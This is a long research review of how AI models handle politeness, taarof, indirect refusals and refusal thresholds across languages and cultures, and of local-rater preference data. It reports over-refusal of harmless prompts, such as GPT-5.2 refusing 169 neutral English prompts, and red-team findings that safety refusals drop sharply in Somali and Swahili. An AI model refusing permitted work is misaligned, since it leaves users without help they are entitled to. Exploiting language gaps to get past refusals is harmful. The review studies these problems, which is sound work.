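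Models did much better on the scenes that call for taarof when prompted in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. Two smaller models, Llama 3 and Dorna (a version of Llama 3 tuned on Persian text), gained 13 and 11. The larger models were evidently able to follow taarof much more often than they did in English. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English scenes barely changed the scores, so the language of the prompt was a far stronger cue than the name of the country. Sakai and colleagues report a similar effect in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirect emails when prompted in Japanese than in English. An Iranian in Toronto who writes in English will therefore probably get replies that follow non-Iranian norms of politeness.

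Intel's Polite Guard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same answers were right by Persian norms. In a typical error, the model immediately accepted a colleague's offer of lunch and asked what there was. A reward model trained on ordinary judgements of courtesy could easily miss the same errors, since thanking the taxi driver and insisting on paying both sound polite.

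Some correct answers were based on bad reasoning. In matched scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o followed the norm 43.6% of the time with a woman and 30.9% with a man. It sometimes justified its answer by saying that men customarily pay, although the norm in these scenes is the same for everyone.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 taarof. Before any teaching, it correctly handled 37% of the taarof scenes in a held-out test set. Twelve examples in the prompt raised this to 58%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, reached 59%. DPO reached 79%, close to the native speakers' score. The DPO model also improved from 63% to 70% where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to decline everything.

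All this took only 532 labelled examples. The model trained by imitation seems to have memorised a good deal, scoring 95% on the training scenes and 64% on new ones, whereas the model trained with DPO scored 74% and 77%. The test set is small, though, with 105 scenes made up of 35 situations in three versions each.

With eleven people in each group, the human scores are rough, although a fall from 82% to 42% is hard to explain by chance. Each scene stops after one reply, while real taarof goes back and forth. The five models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the low scores in English may no longer hold. The gap between the human groups and the lesson that a polite answer can be wrong don't depend on any model.

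### Politeness in translation

Tuning a model's manners in English and translating its replies may not avoid the problem, because translation can change how polite a text is. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, using comments by Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, they trained a model to score politeness from 0 to 1 as native speakers do. In English, "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.02 and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.47. They then checked how closely the scores before and after translation correlated, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they simply asked GPT-4 to translate, the correlation was 0.61 for translations into English and only 0.39 for translations into Japanese.

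Translation moves politeness scores towards the middle of the scale. The scores of comments by Japanese writers had a standard deviation of 0.20, against 0.09 for English comments translated into Japanese. Translation weakens rudeness as well as warmth. One Japanese comment scored 0.25, but its English translation was harmless and scored 0.57. Some of the narrowing may come from the scoring models, which were trained only on native text. Two standard measures of translation quality did not detect the loss.

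Showing GPT-4 five native comments with the intended level of politeness raised the correlation to 0.69 for translations into Spanish and 0.70 for the other three languages. Bilingual raters preferred these translations to ones from a prompt that only asked the model to preserve the style, but for politeness they did so only 61% of the time. The three raters for each language pair hardly agreed with one another. Their choices correlated at 0.167 for politeness and 0.247 for formality, where 0 means no relation. Havaldar and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the subjective task and the small number of items. But a developer who hires a few local raters to correct a model's tone may also find that they disagree, even though they share a first language.

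### Playing an Iranian and serving one

The taarof study presents the task to the model as "a roleplay exercise" and assigns it a part, so the scores measure how well a model portrays an Iranian passenger, guest or employee. Native speakers showed what a person in that position should say, but the study did not ask them what they would like to hear from a chatbot.

When a model portrays people from a particular culture, raters should apply that culture's norms. A novelist writing dialogue set in Tehran, or a fiancé rehearsing dinner with his in-laws, needs the driver to refuse the fare and the guest to decline the first cup of tea. The same mostly applies to ghostwriting, as in the emails to Japanese supervisors, because the user will sign the text and face the consequences.

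An assistant speaking as itself shouldn't always follow the etiquette it would follow when playing a character. Iranian shopkeepers may insist that a customer needn't pay, and a model playing a shopkeeper should do the same. But if a shop's own chatbot said this, some customers would believe it, which would cause real trouble. In one of the test scenes, a boss proposes sushi to an employee with a seafood allergy, and under the etiquette being tested, the employee shouldn't mention the allergy at first. The fine-tuned Llama mentioned avoiding seafood and failed the item. An assistant booking that dinner should also mention that the employee avoids seafood, even though the test would mark this wrong.

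Taarof works between people because both know the words aren't literal and each gets another chance to insist. Users don't share that understanding with software. Even heritage speakers, who grew up around the custom, failed to give the expected reply in 40% of the scenes that called for taarof.

An assistant still has to understand taarof. If a tourist asks whether to accept the driver's offer, it should tell her plainly to insist on paying. If a Persian-speaking user turns down help with "I wouldn't want to trouble you", it might be better to offer again.

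An assistant also cannot avoid choosing how polite to be. In Japanese, it must pick a verb form that implies a relationship to the user, such as that of a shop assistant or a colleague. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that few studies directly compare what users across cultures want. They read what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written when asked how an AI should behave, and found that 22% asked for politeness. Men asked for it less often than women did, and people with graduate degrees less often than others. The regional differences they highlight concern truthfulness, caution, customisation and diversity of viewpoints, rather than politeness.

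Participants were more divided over how human an assistant should seem. Of the 15% who raised the matter, 57% wanted human-like behaviour and 33% rejected it. This is relevant to taarof because a chatbot that pretends to decline a gift is acting very much like a human. But the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers writing whatever came to mind, and the question didn't mention directness.

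Most experiments on tone have not considered culture. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a map with the help of either a friendly chatbot or a curt one. Users were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, but it also repeated its directions when they seemed confused, which users from any culture might appreciate.

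## How much do cultures differ over what to refuse and how to refuse it?

The two replies to the request for a false letter shared a refusal threshold but differed in refusal form. Cultures could differ on either, and people who are strict about what an assistant should refuse may still want it to refuse gently. Researchers have studied form mostly by reading models' refusals in several languages. They have studied thresholds by asking thousands of people what they find offensive or unsafe, and by counting how often models refuse the same request in different languages.

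### Refusals without a "no"

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the broadest comparison of how models refuse. Government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and several other countries gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same prompts in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. An AI judge marked whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and native speakers then checked its verdicts.

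Refusals in most languages came with reasons or legal alternatives, but languages differed in how direct the refusals were. According to the exercise's summary, refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejection because it would seem impolite.

The Farsi results are the most detailed. English refusals tended to begin "I cannot do ...", while Farsi ones gave an explanation first, and many never stated the refusal. When a prompt asked about creating malware, one model's English reply called this unethical and turned to ethical software development, while its Farsi reply only described software development. On a prompt about denying girls an education, the English reply condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi reply may be tactful, but a user who agreed with the premise could easily miss the disagreement.

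The evidence for the other three languages is thinner. French refusals always came with a justification, but the French team quotes one that opens with the equivalent of "I cannot provide legal advice", which is as direct as anything in English. The Korean team's main example is a user's complaint that trademark law favours big companies. The English reply corrects the user, while the Korean one sympathises and suggests public support for small creators. The replies differ in tact, but neither is a refusal. Cantonese isn't on the summary's list, but the Cantonese reviewer found both open refusals and replies much like the Farsi ones, which steered the user towards something harmless without confrontation.

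The AI judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. It also did badly in Japanese, finding only 67 of the 152 refusals that native speakers counted in 400 replies from one model, and 150 of 224 for the other model. It is unclear how many of the missed refusals were indirect, and 62% of the replies in the Japanese test were in English. But if a judge like this supplies the preferences for tuning and its rubric requires a refusal, an indirect refusal can be rated lower simply because the judge fails to detect it.

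One person reviewed all the Farsi replies, and most other languages had few reviewers. The results come from a single run per language. Reviewers could see which model had written a reply and what the AI judge had decided, which may have swayed them. Testing ended in early 2025, so both models are old. The exercise gives no figure for how often refusals were indirect. It is good evidence that the form of a refusal can change with the language, but weak evidence about what users want, because it describes how models refuse Farsi speakers rather than how Farsi speakers would like a model to refuse them.

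### What people find offensive or unsafe

A rater who finds an answer offensive or unsafe will usually prefer a refusal, so judgements of offence are a rough guide to refusal thresholds. Researchers at Google collected such judgements for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated 40 social media comments in English, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and then answered a questionnaire about moral concerns.

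Ratings of comments varied substantially from region to region, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and social status. Two moral concerns, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), explained part of the gap. People in some regions hold these concerns more strongly, and people who hold them strongly tend to rate comments differently wherever they live.

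*D3CODE*, the successor paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), analyses the same participants' ratings, so it isn't an independent test. It does show that a rater's region is a very weak guide to their ratings, because people in the same region hardly agree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 for raters from the same region, and between 0.09 and 0.11 for raters from different regions. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa and North America agreed noticeably more with people from their own region than with outsiders, but raters in the region around China didn't.

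Regions disagreed most over comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims, Christians or transgender people. One commenter asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law an iota". Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region judged the comment offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China judged it not offensive. These regions do not appear to split simply into religious and secular, or into the West and everyone else.

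These figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary text, because the researchers picked many comments that earlier raters had found borderline. A rater who finds a comment offensive may also still want a model to translate or discuss it. Davani and colleagues warn against using the results to set different moderation policies for different groups.

Judgements about chatbot replies are more directly relevant to refusal. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that raters from different regions differed significantly on the safety of such replies. Raters from different annotation platforms did too, so some of the apparent difference between countries may come from which platform recruited the raters.

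In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their age, gender or ethnicity. Out of 1,062 candidates they found eight, including D3CODE and PRISM. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics. Across all eight datasets, adding cultural zones explained on average only 4.6% of the remaining variation between raters.

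Cultures can disagree sharply about particular items even when they differ little on average. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by the two World Values Survey scales, traditional against secular and survival against self-expression. They looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most datasets, about 10% of items met this test, or about 3% when the researchers required more certainty. In one such item, a commenter asks in disgust when the Roman Catholic Church will "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to the comment, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

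In DICES-990, one of the eight datasets, raters in the United States and India judge 990 conversations with a chatbot. The question, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human answers, is whether the chatbot's last response seems unsafe "for any reason", including bias, bad advice and false claims. In one conversation the response is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." By Saakyan and colleagues' measure, the Indian raters alone judged 107 of the 990 responses unsafe, and the American raters alone judged 23 unsafe. An all-American pool would therefore have passed about a tenth of the responses despite objections from most Indian raters.

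An AI judge would not have filled the gap. The same researchers asked four models, two fine-tuned and two given only instructions, to predict what each of the four groups would say. On D3CODE, the only dataset in this test with all four groups, the models did not reliably beat a program that always answers "unsafe".

### The same request in another language

Models' refusal thresholds also change with the language of the prompt, and often by much more than people's judgements change with region. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), researchers gave four small open models 100 prompts in English and in Somali:

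| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% |

This comparison doesn't show that Somali speakers are permissive, because the four models differ too much from one another and nothing in it reflects what Somali speakers think.

The gap also exists for harmless prompts, where a lower refusal rate is better. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Google's Gemini refused none in either language. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of GPT-5.2's refusals. The difference between languages is likely because developers do most safety training in English, so the model learned to react to particular English words rather than to what a sentence means.

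A shortage of training text can't fully explain the results in Swahili, because models respond similarly in some large languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of text. The journalist Kelsey Piper had human translators put 15 questions, based on the World Values Survey, into five languages, and asked three models each question three times per language (Piper (2025), *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*). The models usually answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese the borderline questions that they sometimes refused in English. They also refused these questions in French and, less often, in Spanish.

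*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds a contrast between two major languages, with models refusing far more often in Spanish than in Chinese. The models had to rewrite hateful sentences without the hate, so a refusal was a mistake. Sentence length did not explain the difference. The researchers suspect that informal or idiomatic Spanish triggers refusals, and that the models are less sensitive to toxic language in Chinese.

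These patterns are unstable, as results in Hindi show. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models to score topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". Hindi was one of the languages in which Piper had seen few refusals, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in it. No other combination of model and language behaved like this. The two tests used different prompts and models in different months, but a Hindi norm of refusal is unlikely to appear in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and not in Claude Opus 4.6.

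The scores themselves look more like cultural differences. Under Arabic prompts, all four models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower and religion higher. Their ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech changed much less. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which few people would have predicted from Chinese public opinion. The test covers only four languages, and imperfect translation could account for some of the differences.

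Piper found that most answers barely varied by language, which may be because models reason in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did so before replying in the user's language. One answer that did vary was ChatGPT's list of the qualities children should learn. In Chinese it put good manners and hard work near the top, and in English it led with tolerance. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, which makes it harder to attribute ChatGPT's difference to Chinese culture.

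### Noticing a local taboo

Some cultural mistakes don't call for a refusal. A user in Türkiye might ask for help planning the cleanup after a party and mention that she will throw away the leftover bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. Refusing to help would be absurd. A good reply would help with the plan and perhaps mention the bread.

One of the two parts of *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's replies show awareness of local sensitivities in everyday requests. The benchmark has 5,500 cases in ten countries, each paired with one language, and 1,000 of the cases contain such a sensitivity. These cover gifts and symbols, food, death and mourning, public conduct, rank and forms of address, and local law. Chrysanthemums, for instance, are a poor thank-you gift in France because they signify death. Two native speakers per country chose the final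 cases, and the score is the share of relevant replies that show awareness of the sensitivity.

The other 4,500 cases are harmful requests adapted to each country, which a model should refuse. A model's results on the two parts can be very different:

| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Taboos noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 76% |
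| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99% | 14% |

Among the ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested, those that gave fewer unsafe replies tended to notice more taboos (r = −0.74). But three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, accounted for most of that correlation. Among the other seven it was −0.27, too weak to distinguish from no relation. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests in Korean therefore has little reason to expect it to be tactful by Korean standards.

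The models identified the taboos 83% of the time on average when a short question raised the sensitive act directly, but 50% of the time when the act was a detail in a longer request. The identification rate was highest for American cases (70%) and lowest for Turkish and Indian ones (39% and 38%).

The scoring assumes that users want to hear about the taboo. A Turkish user who throws bread away may know the custom but not share it, and might find the reminder patronising. The native speakers who selected the cases all had degrees, and they agreed only moderately on how sensitive each case was. A high score shows that a model notices what educated locals think would give offence, which is useful, but it doesn't show when the model should mention it.

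### Norms or weak language ability?

A model can have a low rate of unsafe replies because it did not understand the requests. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for a particular country's language, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from real refusals. The local models that gave fewer unsafe replies tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (r = −0.81), partly because a reply cannot be both unsafe and irrelevant. But of the seven local models with unsafe replies below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than real refusals. CroissantLLM, a French–English model, gave unsafe replies only 8% of the time, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, so the 8% should not be read as caution. The ten leading models almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent replies, so this problem mainly affects smaller or weaker models.

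*TukaBench* (2026) separates refusals from replies that were off-target or made no sense, using harmless prompts in English and several African languages. Models refused a large share of these prompts, often nearly half, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Off-target and nonsensical replies were more common in the African languages. Counting every unhelpful reply as a refusal would have made the models' poor comprehension look like an African preference for caution.

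Weak language ability affects AI judges too. In the International Network's exercise, the judge failed to recognise a Swahili refusal even though it opened with a direct "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model shows what it knows about a culture. In *XL-SafetyBench*, models noticed more taboos from countries with non-European languages when the scenarios were in English. But models followed taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness, far more often in Persian. Noticing a taboo in a long request takes good comprehension, whereas following taarof means producing the expected reply, and Persian text is full of examples to copy. So a low score in the local language may reflect poor comprehension rather than ignorance of the custom.

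Differences in raters' norms are clearest between people who judged the same text. Language might still affect their judgments, since participants in the offensiveness study read comments in English and many had another first language. But all of them reported good English, and people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they did not understand a comment (6% of the time, against 2% in sub-Saharan Africa). Poor English is therefore unlikely to explain the regional gaps, unless people elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion. The disagreements over religion and sexuality look like real differences in how readily people find a comment offensive, though they occur within every region as well as between regions.

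Indirect refusals in Farsi probably reflect a convention as well, but there is little reason to think the models learned it from Farsi-speaking raters, because one of the two models in the joint exercise officially supports only English. The Canadian reviewer suggests that the models learned it from Farsi text. If so, tuning on comparisons by raters who prefer an explicit "I can't" could unintentionally remove it.

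The gaps in refusal rates between English and Somali or Swahili are consistent with safety training that did not carry over from English. Raters' norms don't explain them, and in GPT-5.2's case neither does poor comprehension alone. Refusing 7% of prompts in Somali and all of them in English doesn't reflect anyone's norms, so a developer who wants to know which prompts Somali speakers would want refused will have to ask them.

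## What does annotation by local raters gain, and where does it fall short?

A developer who wants Somali speakers' views on refusal has to hire some of them and decide what work to give them. Projects that describe their data as local have used local people in different ways. In some, local people wrote the requests and a model judged the answers. In others, they judged the answers themselves, or only checked material that a model had drafted from English sources.

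### Local prompts, distant judge

The red-teaming dataset that Aakanksha and colleagues built in 2024 is an early example. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The dataset contains 7,419 prompts written by native speakers, who marked 34% of the harms as local, meaning a reader needs cultural or historical knowledge to recognise them fully. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

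The researchers then tuned a small model, Aya 23, in six of the eight languages. About 15% of the training data concerned safety, and they varied whether those examples came from global harms, local harms or both. This is how far harmful answers fell, compared with the untuned model, after training by imitation and then DPO:

| Safety examples | Answers to global prompts | Answers to local prompts |
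| --- | --- | --- |
| Global harms only | −66.2% | −59.3% |
| Local harms only | −77.8% | −71.1% |
| Both | −64.3% | −59.7% |

Training on examples of local harms alone reduced global harms more than training on examples of global harms did. If that holds up, a developer can pay for local examples without losing general safety. Oddly, adding global examples to the local ones made the model worse at avoiding both kinds of harm, and Aakanksha and colleagues call for more research to explain this. A model generated the training prompts by rewriting only 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, so the result may partly depend on which prompts the researchers picked.

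The prompts were local, but GPT-4 chose the preferred answers for training and also graded the results in the table. Native speakers rated 30.5% of a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of harm as harmful, compared with 14.4% by GPT-4's count. Harmful answers fell by roughly half after tuning on either count. But if GPT-4 doesn't recognize that an answer offends Hindi speakers, it could prefer that answer during training and then grade it as harmless in the test. In French, harmful answers to local prompts rose after tuning, even by GPT-4's count.

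### Knowledge or manners?

A year later, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, put native speakers in the judge's seat. Their dataset has 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and about 31,700 answers, mostly from nine models, which native speakers scored from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and tuned four small models on the pairs with DPO. These are the average scores on held-out questions, before and after tuning:

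| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing each answer with a human-written one, and its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93).

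In ten of the twelve combinations of model and language, the native data beat every general-purpose preference dataset the researchers tried. Some of those datasets were 3 to 17 times larger, though the Chinese ones were similar in size. Most of the general data was machine-translated from English, with labels that favoured responses GPT-4 had written or ranked higher.

The native raters may not account for the whole gain, because the questions changed along with the raters. A model trained on questions about Chinese customs should do better on a test about Chinese customs, whoever judged the answers. Guo and colleagues' results with another method, MAPO, on the same questions provide a partial check. MAPO takes its preferences from a translation model's scores of the tuned model's own answers, with no human judgement. Averaged over the twelve combinations, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points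 and the native speakers' preferences raised them by 0.38. The raters therefore seem to add something, but MAPO achieved about 70% of the improvement without them.

Preferences seem to be a poor way to supply missing facts. This narrower claim fits the data better than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that preference tuning strengthens strong models and does little for weak ones. Mistral fits their conclusion, but Llama started only slightly above it in Chinese and gained more than any other model. Mistral's score on Chinese people, places and products fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after tuning. Models given extra training on Japanese text did far better. That training raised Llama's score in Japanese from 2.63 to 5.69, and tuning on native preferences added another 0.32. The preferences raised Mistral's score by 0.40 points after the extra Japanese training and by 0.01 without it.

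All of this measures cultural knowledge much more than manners. The questions cover who founded Saudi Arabia, what a proverb means, or whether one may call an older Chinese person by their first name. A model that correctly explains the rule about first names gets a high score, even if it addresses the user in a way a Chinese reader would find rude. The rating instructions also focus on knowledge. Raters had to consider accuracy, relevance and detail, rely on the reference answer, and score anything with wrong information below 6.

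Guo and colleagues found a good reason to ask local people about manners. Native speakers said they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions on social norms without looking anything up, compared with 17% to 70% of those on cultural entities such as historical figures and local products. Web searches showed nearly the opposite pattern, and even the best of Google's top ten results for social norms scored under 3 out of 10 on average. For norms and everyday habits, English searches often turned up better material than searches in the local language, probably because foreigners write about customs that puzzle them, while locals don't write down what everyone around them knows. A model trained on text will therefore learn a good deal of Chinese etiquette from visitors' accounts, and Chinese raters can correct it.

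*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges predict Indonesian raters' preferences. Native speakers wrote 522 prompts and rated five models' answers to each for relevance and fluency, which gave 4,099 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers then asked twelve models to guess which answer the raters had preferred, but did not tune a model on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 74%, compared with 50% for chance. GPT-4.1 scored 70% overall, 63% when its instructions were also in Indonesian, and 62% on safety prompts. A developer who replaced the raters with either model would have contradicted their preferences on at least a quarter of the pairs, and relevance and fluency should be easier for an outsider to judge than courtesy. Newer models may do better.

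### Twenty-two countries that share a language

"Arabic-speaking raters" is too broad a category for questions of etiquette, because norms differ between Arab countries. Alcohol is illegal in Kuwait and Libya, legal in licensed venues in Jordan, and unremarkable in most Lebanese restaurants. Couples can hold hands in the street in Lebanon but should avoid it in Egypt. These examples come from ArabPref, a dataset that Liang, Orel and colleagues presented in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (October 2026). It covers all 22 members of the Arab League in English and Modern Standard Arabic, and each preference pair contrasts advice that suits one country with advice that doesn't.

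Liang and colleagues told annotators to work only on their own country's file and to answer from life experience, without help from GPT. Of the 40 annotators, 95% lived in their native country, and the rest were native speakers who had spent over 15 years in the region.

These precautions protected only the test data. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written the pairs from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of customs, all in English. Annotators then reviewed the test pairs and threw out about 15% of them, while the 15,530 training pairs in each language went through automatic filters alone. Some countries' files fared much worse than others:

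| Country | Test pairs drafted | Test pairs that annotators kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 329 | 329 |
| Tunisia | 405 | 317 |
| Djibouti | 137 | 51 |
| Somalia | 144 | 32 |

If annotators had reviewed the 488 Somali training pairs and rejected them at the same rate, they would have discarded about 380. With only two or three annotators per country, some of the contrast between countries may reflect how strict each annotator was. A model getting Egypt right 329 times out of 329 is a little hard to believe. Still, a Somali user has reason to worry about a model trained on this material, and nobody would have known that without Somali reviewers.

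Tuning with DPO changed how well models wrote about Arab customs more than it changed what they knew about them. Liang and colleagues tested the models on countries and topics that the training pairs had not combined. GPT-4o scored written answers for cultural fit from 1 to 5, and a separate multiple-choice test asked which behaviour suits a given country:

| Model and language | Cultural fit of written answers | Correct multiple-choice answers |
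| --- | --- | --- |
| Jais 7B, English | 3.41 → 4.33 | 49.6% → 52.6% |
| Jais 7B, Arabic | 3.40 → 4.24 | 39.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 3.41 → 4.26 | 63.3% → 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic | 3.89 → 4.01 | 57.6% → 58.0% |

After tuning, Jais, a model built for Arabic, improved by 0.84 points on written answers in Arabic but by less than one percentage point at choosing the right behaviour in a multiple-choice test. The multiple-choice test is hard because two of the wrong options are usually real customs from other Arab countries. But scores on the written test may also be too high. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference produced by the same process as the training data, so a model that had learned the general style of such advice could score well without distinguishing Omani customs from Mauritanian ones. Larger models did better without tuning. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79%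 of the time in English and 76% in Arabic.

ArabPref's prompts are also written from a visitor's point of view. In a typical one, the user begins with "I want to visit a family in Egypt" and asks about gifts. An Egyptian who asks a model tuned on ArabPref for help with a spreadsheet may notice no difference in how it speaks to her.

### Twenty Malaysians, 107 prompts

Raters from the right country may still want different answers. Malaysia has large Malay, Chinese and Indian communities and many indigenous peoples. In a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, 49% of young people favoured keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Malaysians may also date their independence to either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia.

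Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that preference data erases this variety. They had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on topics such as language policy, religion and work. Three raters judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers each won majority approval. In those cases, a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard another that most raters also accepted. Chua and colleagues call these discarded answers "hidden consensus" and read them as signs of coexisting cultural frames.

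The 79% sounds high until one notices how readily people accepted answers. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65%. Suppose that each rater had accepted each answer with a 65% chance, regardless of the prompt, the answer or anybody's background. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 = 0.717

and the chance that at least two of the three answers to a prompt win such a majority would be

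0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 = 0.805

That comes to 86 of the 107 prompts, and the study found 85. Its other counts are also close to what independent acceptance would give:

| Result | Expected | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted answers | 86 | 85 |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers | 20 | 23 |
| Judgements that accept more than one answer (of 321) | 230 | 225 |
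| Judgements that reject all three answers (of 321) | 14 | 6 |

The 79% would look the same with or without cultural frames behind it, and three Canadians who accepted 65% of answers would probably produce it too. That doesn't mean the participants answered at random. To detect the frames, researchers would need enough people from each community judging the same prompts to see whether Sabahans accept an answer that people in Kuala Lumpur reject. Chua and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they randomly assigned three raters to each prompt.

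The acceptance rate may also be high because the answers were often similarly hedged, which made them easy to accept together. The researchers wanted one answer to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to weigh both sides, but on sensitive prompts the models often drifted towards the same cautious position.

Part of the argument still holds, because raters who were free to accept several answers did so in 70% of judgements, and a forced choice between two answers would have hidden that. Chance can't explain their written reasons either. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about office life. Two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits, because it explained something the first one left out. A developer who records only the winner would know that the practical answer was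 better, but not that the other was also acceptable.

How much this matters depends on the training method. Training a model to imitate only the top answer discards the runner-up, and in 44 of the 107 prompts the top place was a tie, so an arbitrary rule would decide what the model learns. A reward model handles ties better, because two answers that raters like equally should earn about the same reward. But when raters slightly prefer one kind of answer, tuning can turn that into a strong preference in the model, as in the invented example of the two pools.

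### Who counts as local

Each of these projects defined a local rater differently. Aakanksha and colleagues chose native speakers of a language, who for Spanish or French could come from dozens of countries. Liang and colleagues chose nationals, nearly all of whom lived in their own country. Guo and colleagues required raters to have lived in the culture for more than five years, but their Chinese and Arab raters were international students, and their Japanese raters were graduates who had worked or lived abroad.

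Raters who have left home notice norms that residents take for granted. Guo and colleagues had their annotators search social media for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad" for ideas about such norms. But emigrants may remember customs as they were when they left, or drift towards those of their new country. Heritage speakers of Persian followed taarof much less often than native speakers did. None of the five projects had residents and emigrants judge the same answers, so it isn't known how much their judgments would differ. The right choice of raters also depends on who will use the model. If it will serve Iranians in Toronto, the local raters are people from that community.

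Local raters aren't necessarily typical of the place where they live. The Malaysian sample had 15 women and 5 men, and 15 of the 20 held degrees. Nine were ethnic Chinese and five were Malay, though Malays are the country's largest group. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were few and came from a narrow demographic, in a country of well over 200 million people. People who read long chatbot answers for pay tend to be educated, online and comfortable with English. The ArabPref guidelines required good English even of annotators who were judging the customs of Yemen. An older woman in rural Yemen is therefore much less likely to be asked, even though she is more local than any of those annotators.

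High agreement among local raters can be misleading. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within each of Guo and colleagues' three cultures was between 0.84 and 0.92, and agreement among Wiyono and colleagues' raters was 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency. When Davani and colleagues asked people from the same region which comments were offensive, they hardly agreed. Guo and colleagues' raters weren't necessarily more united, because they were marking factual answers against a reference. The ideal answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, for example, is that some do and many don't. Guo and colleagues had also removed the controversial questions, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated.

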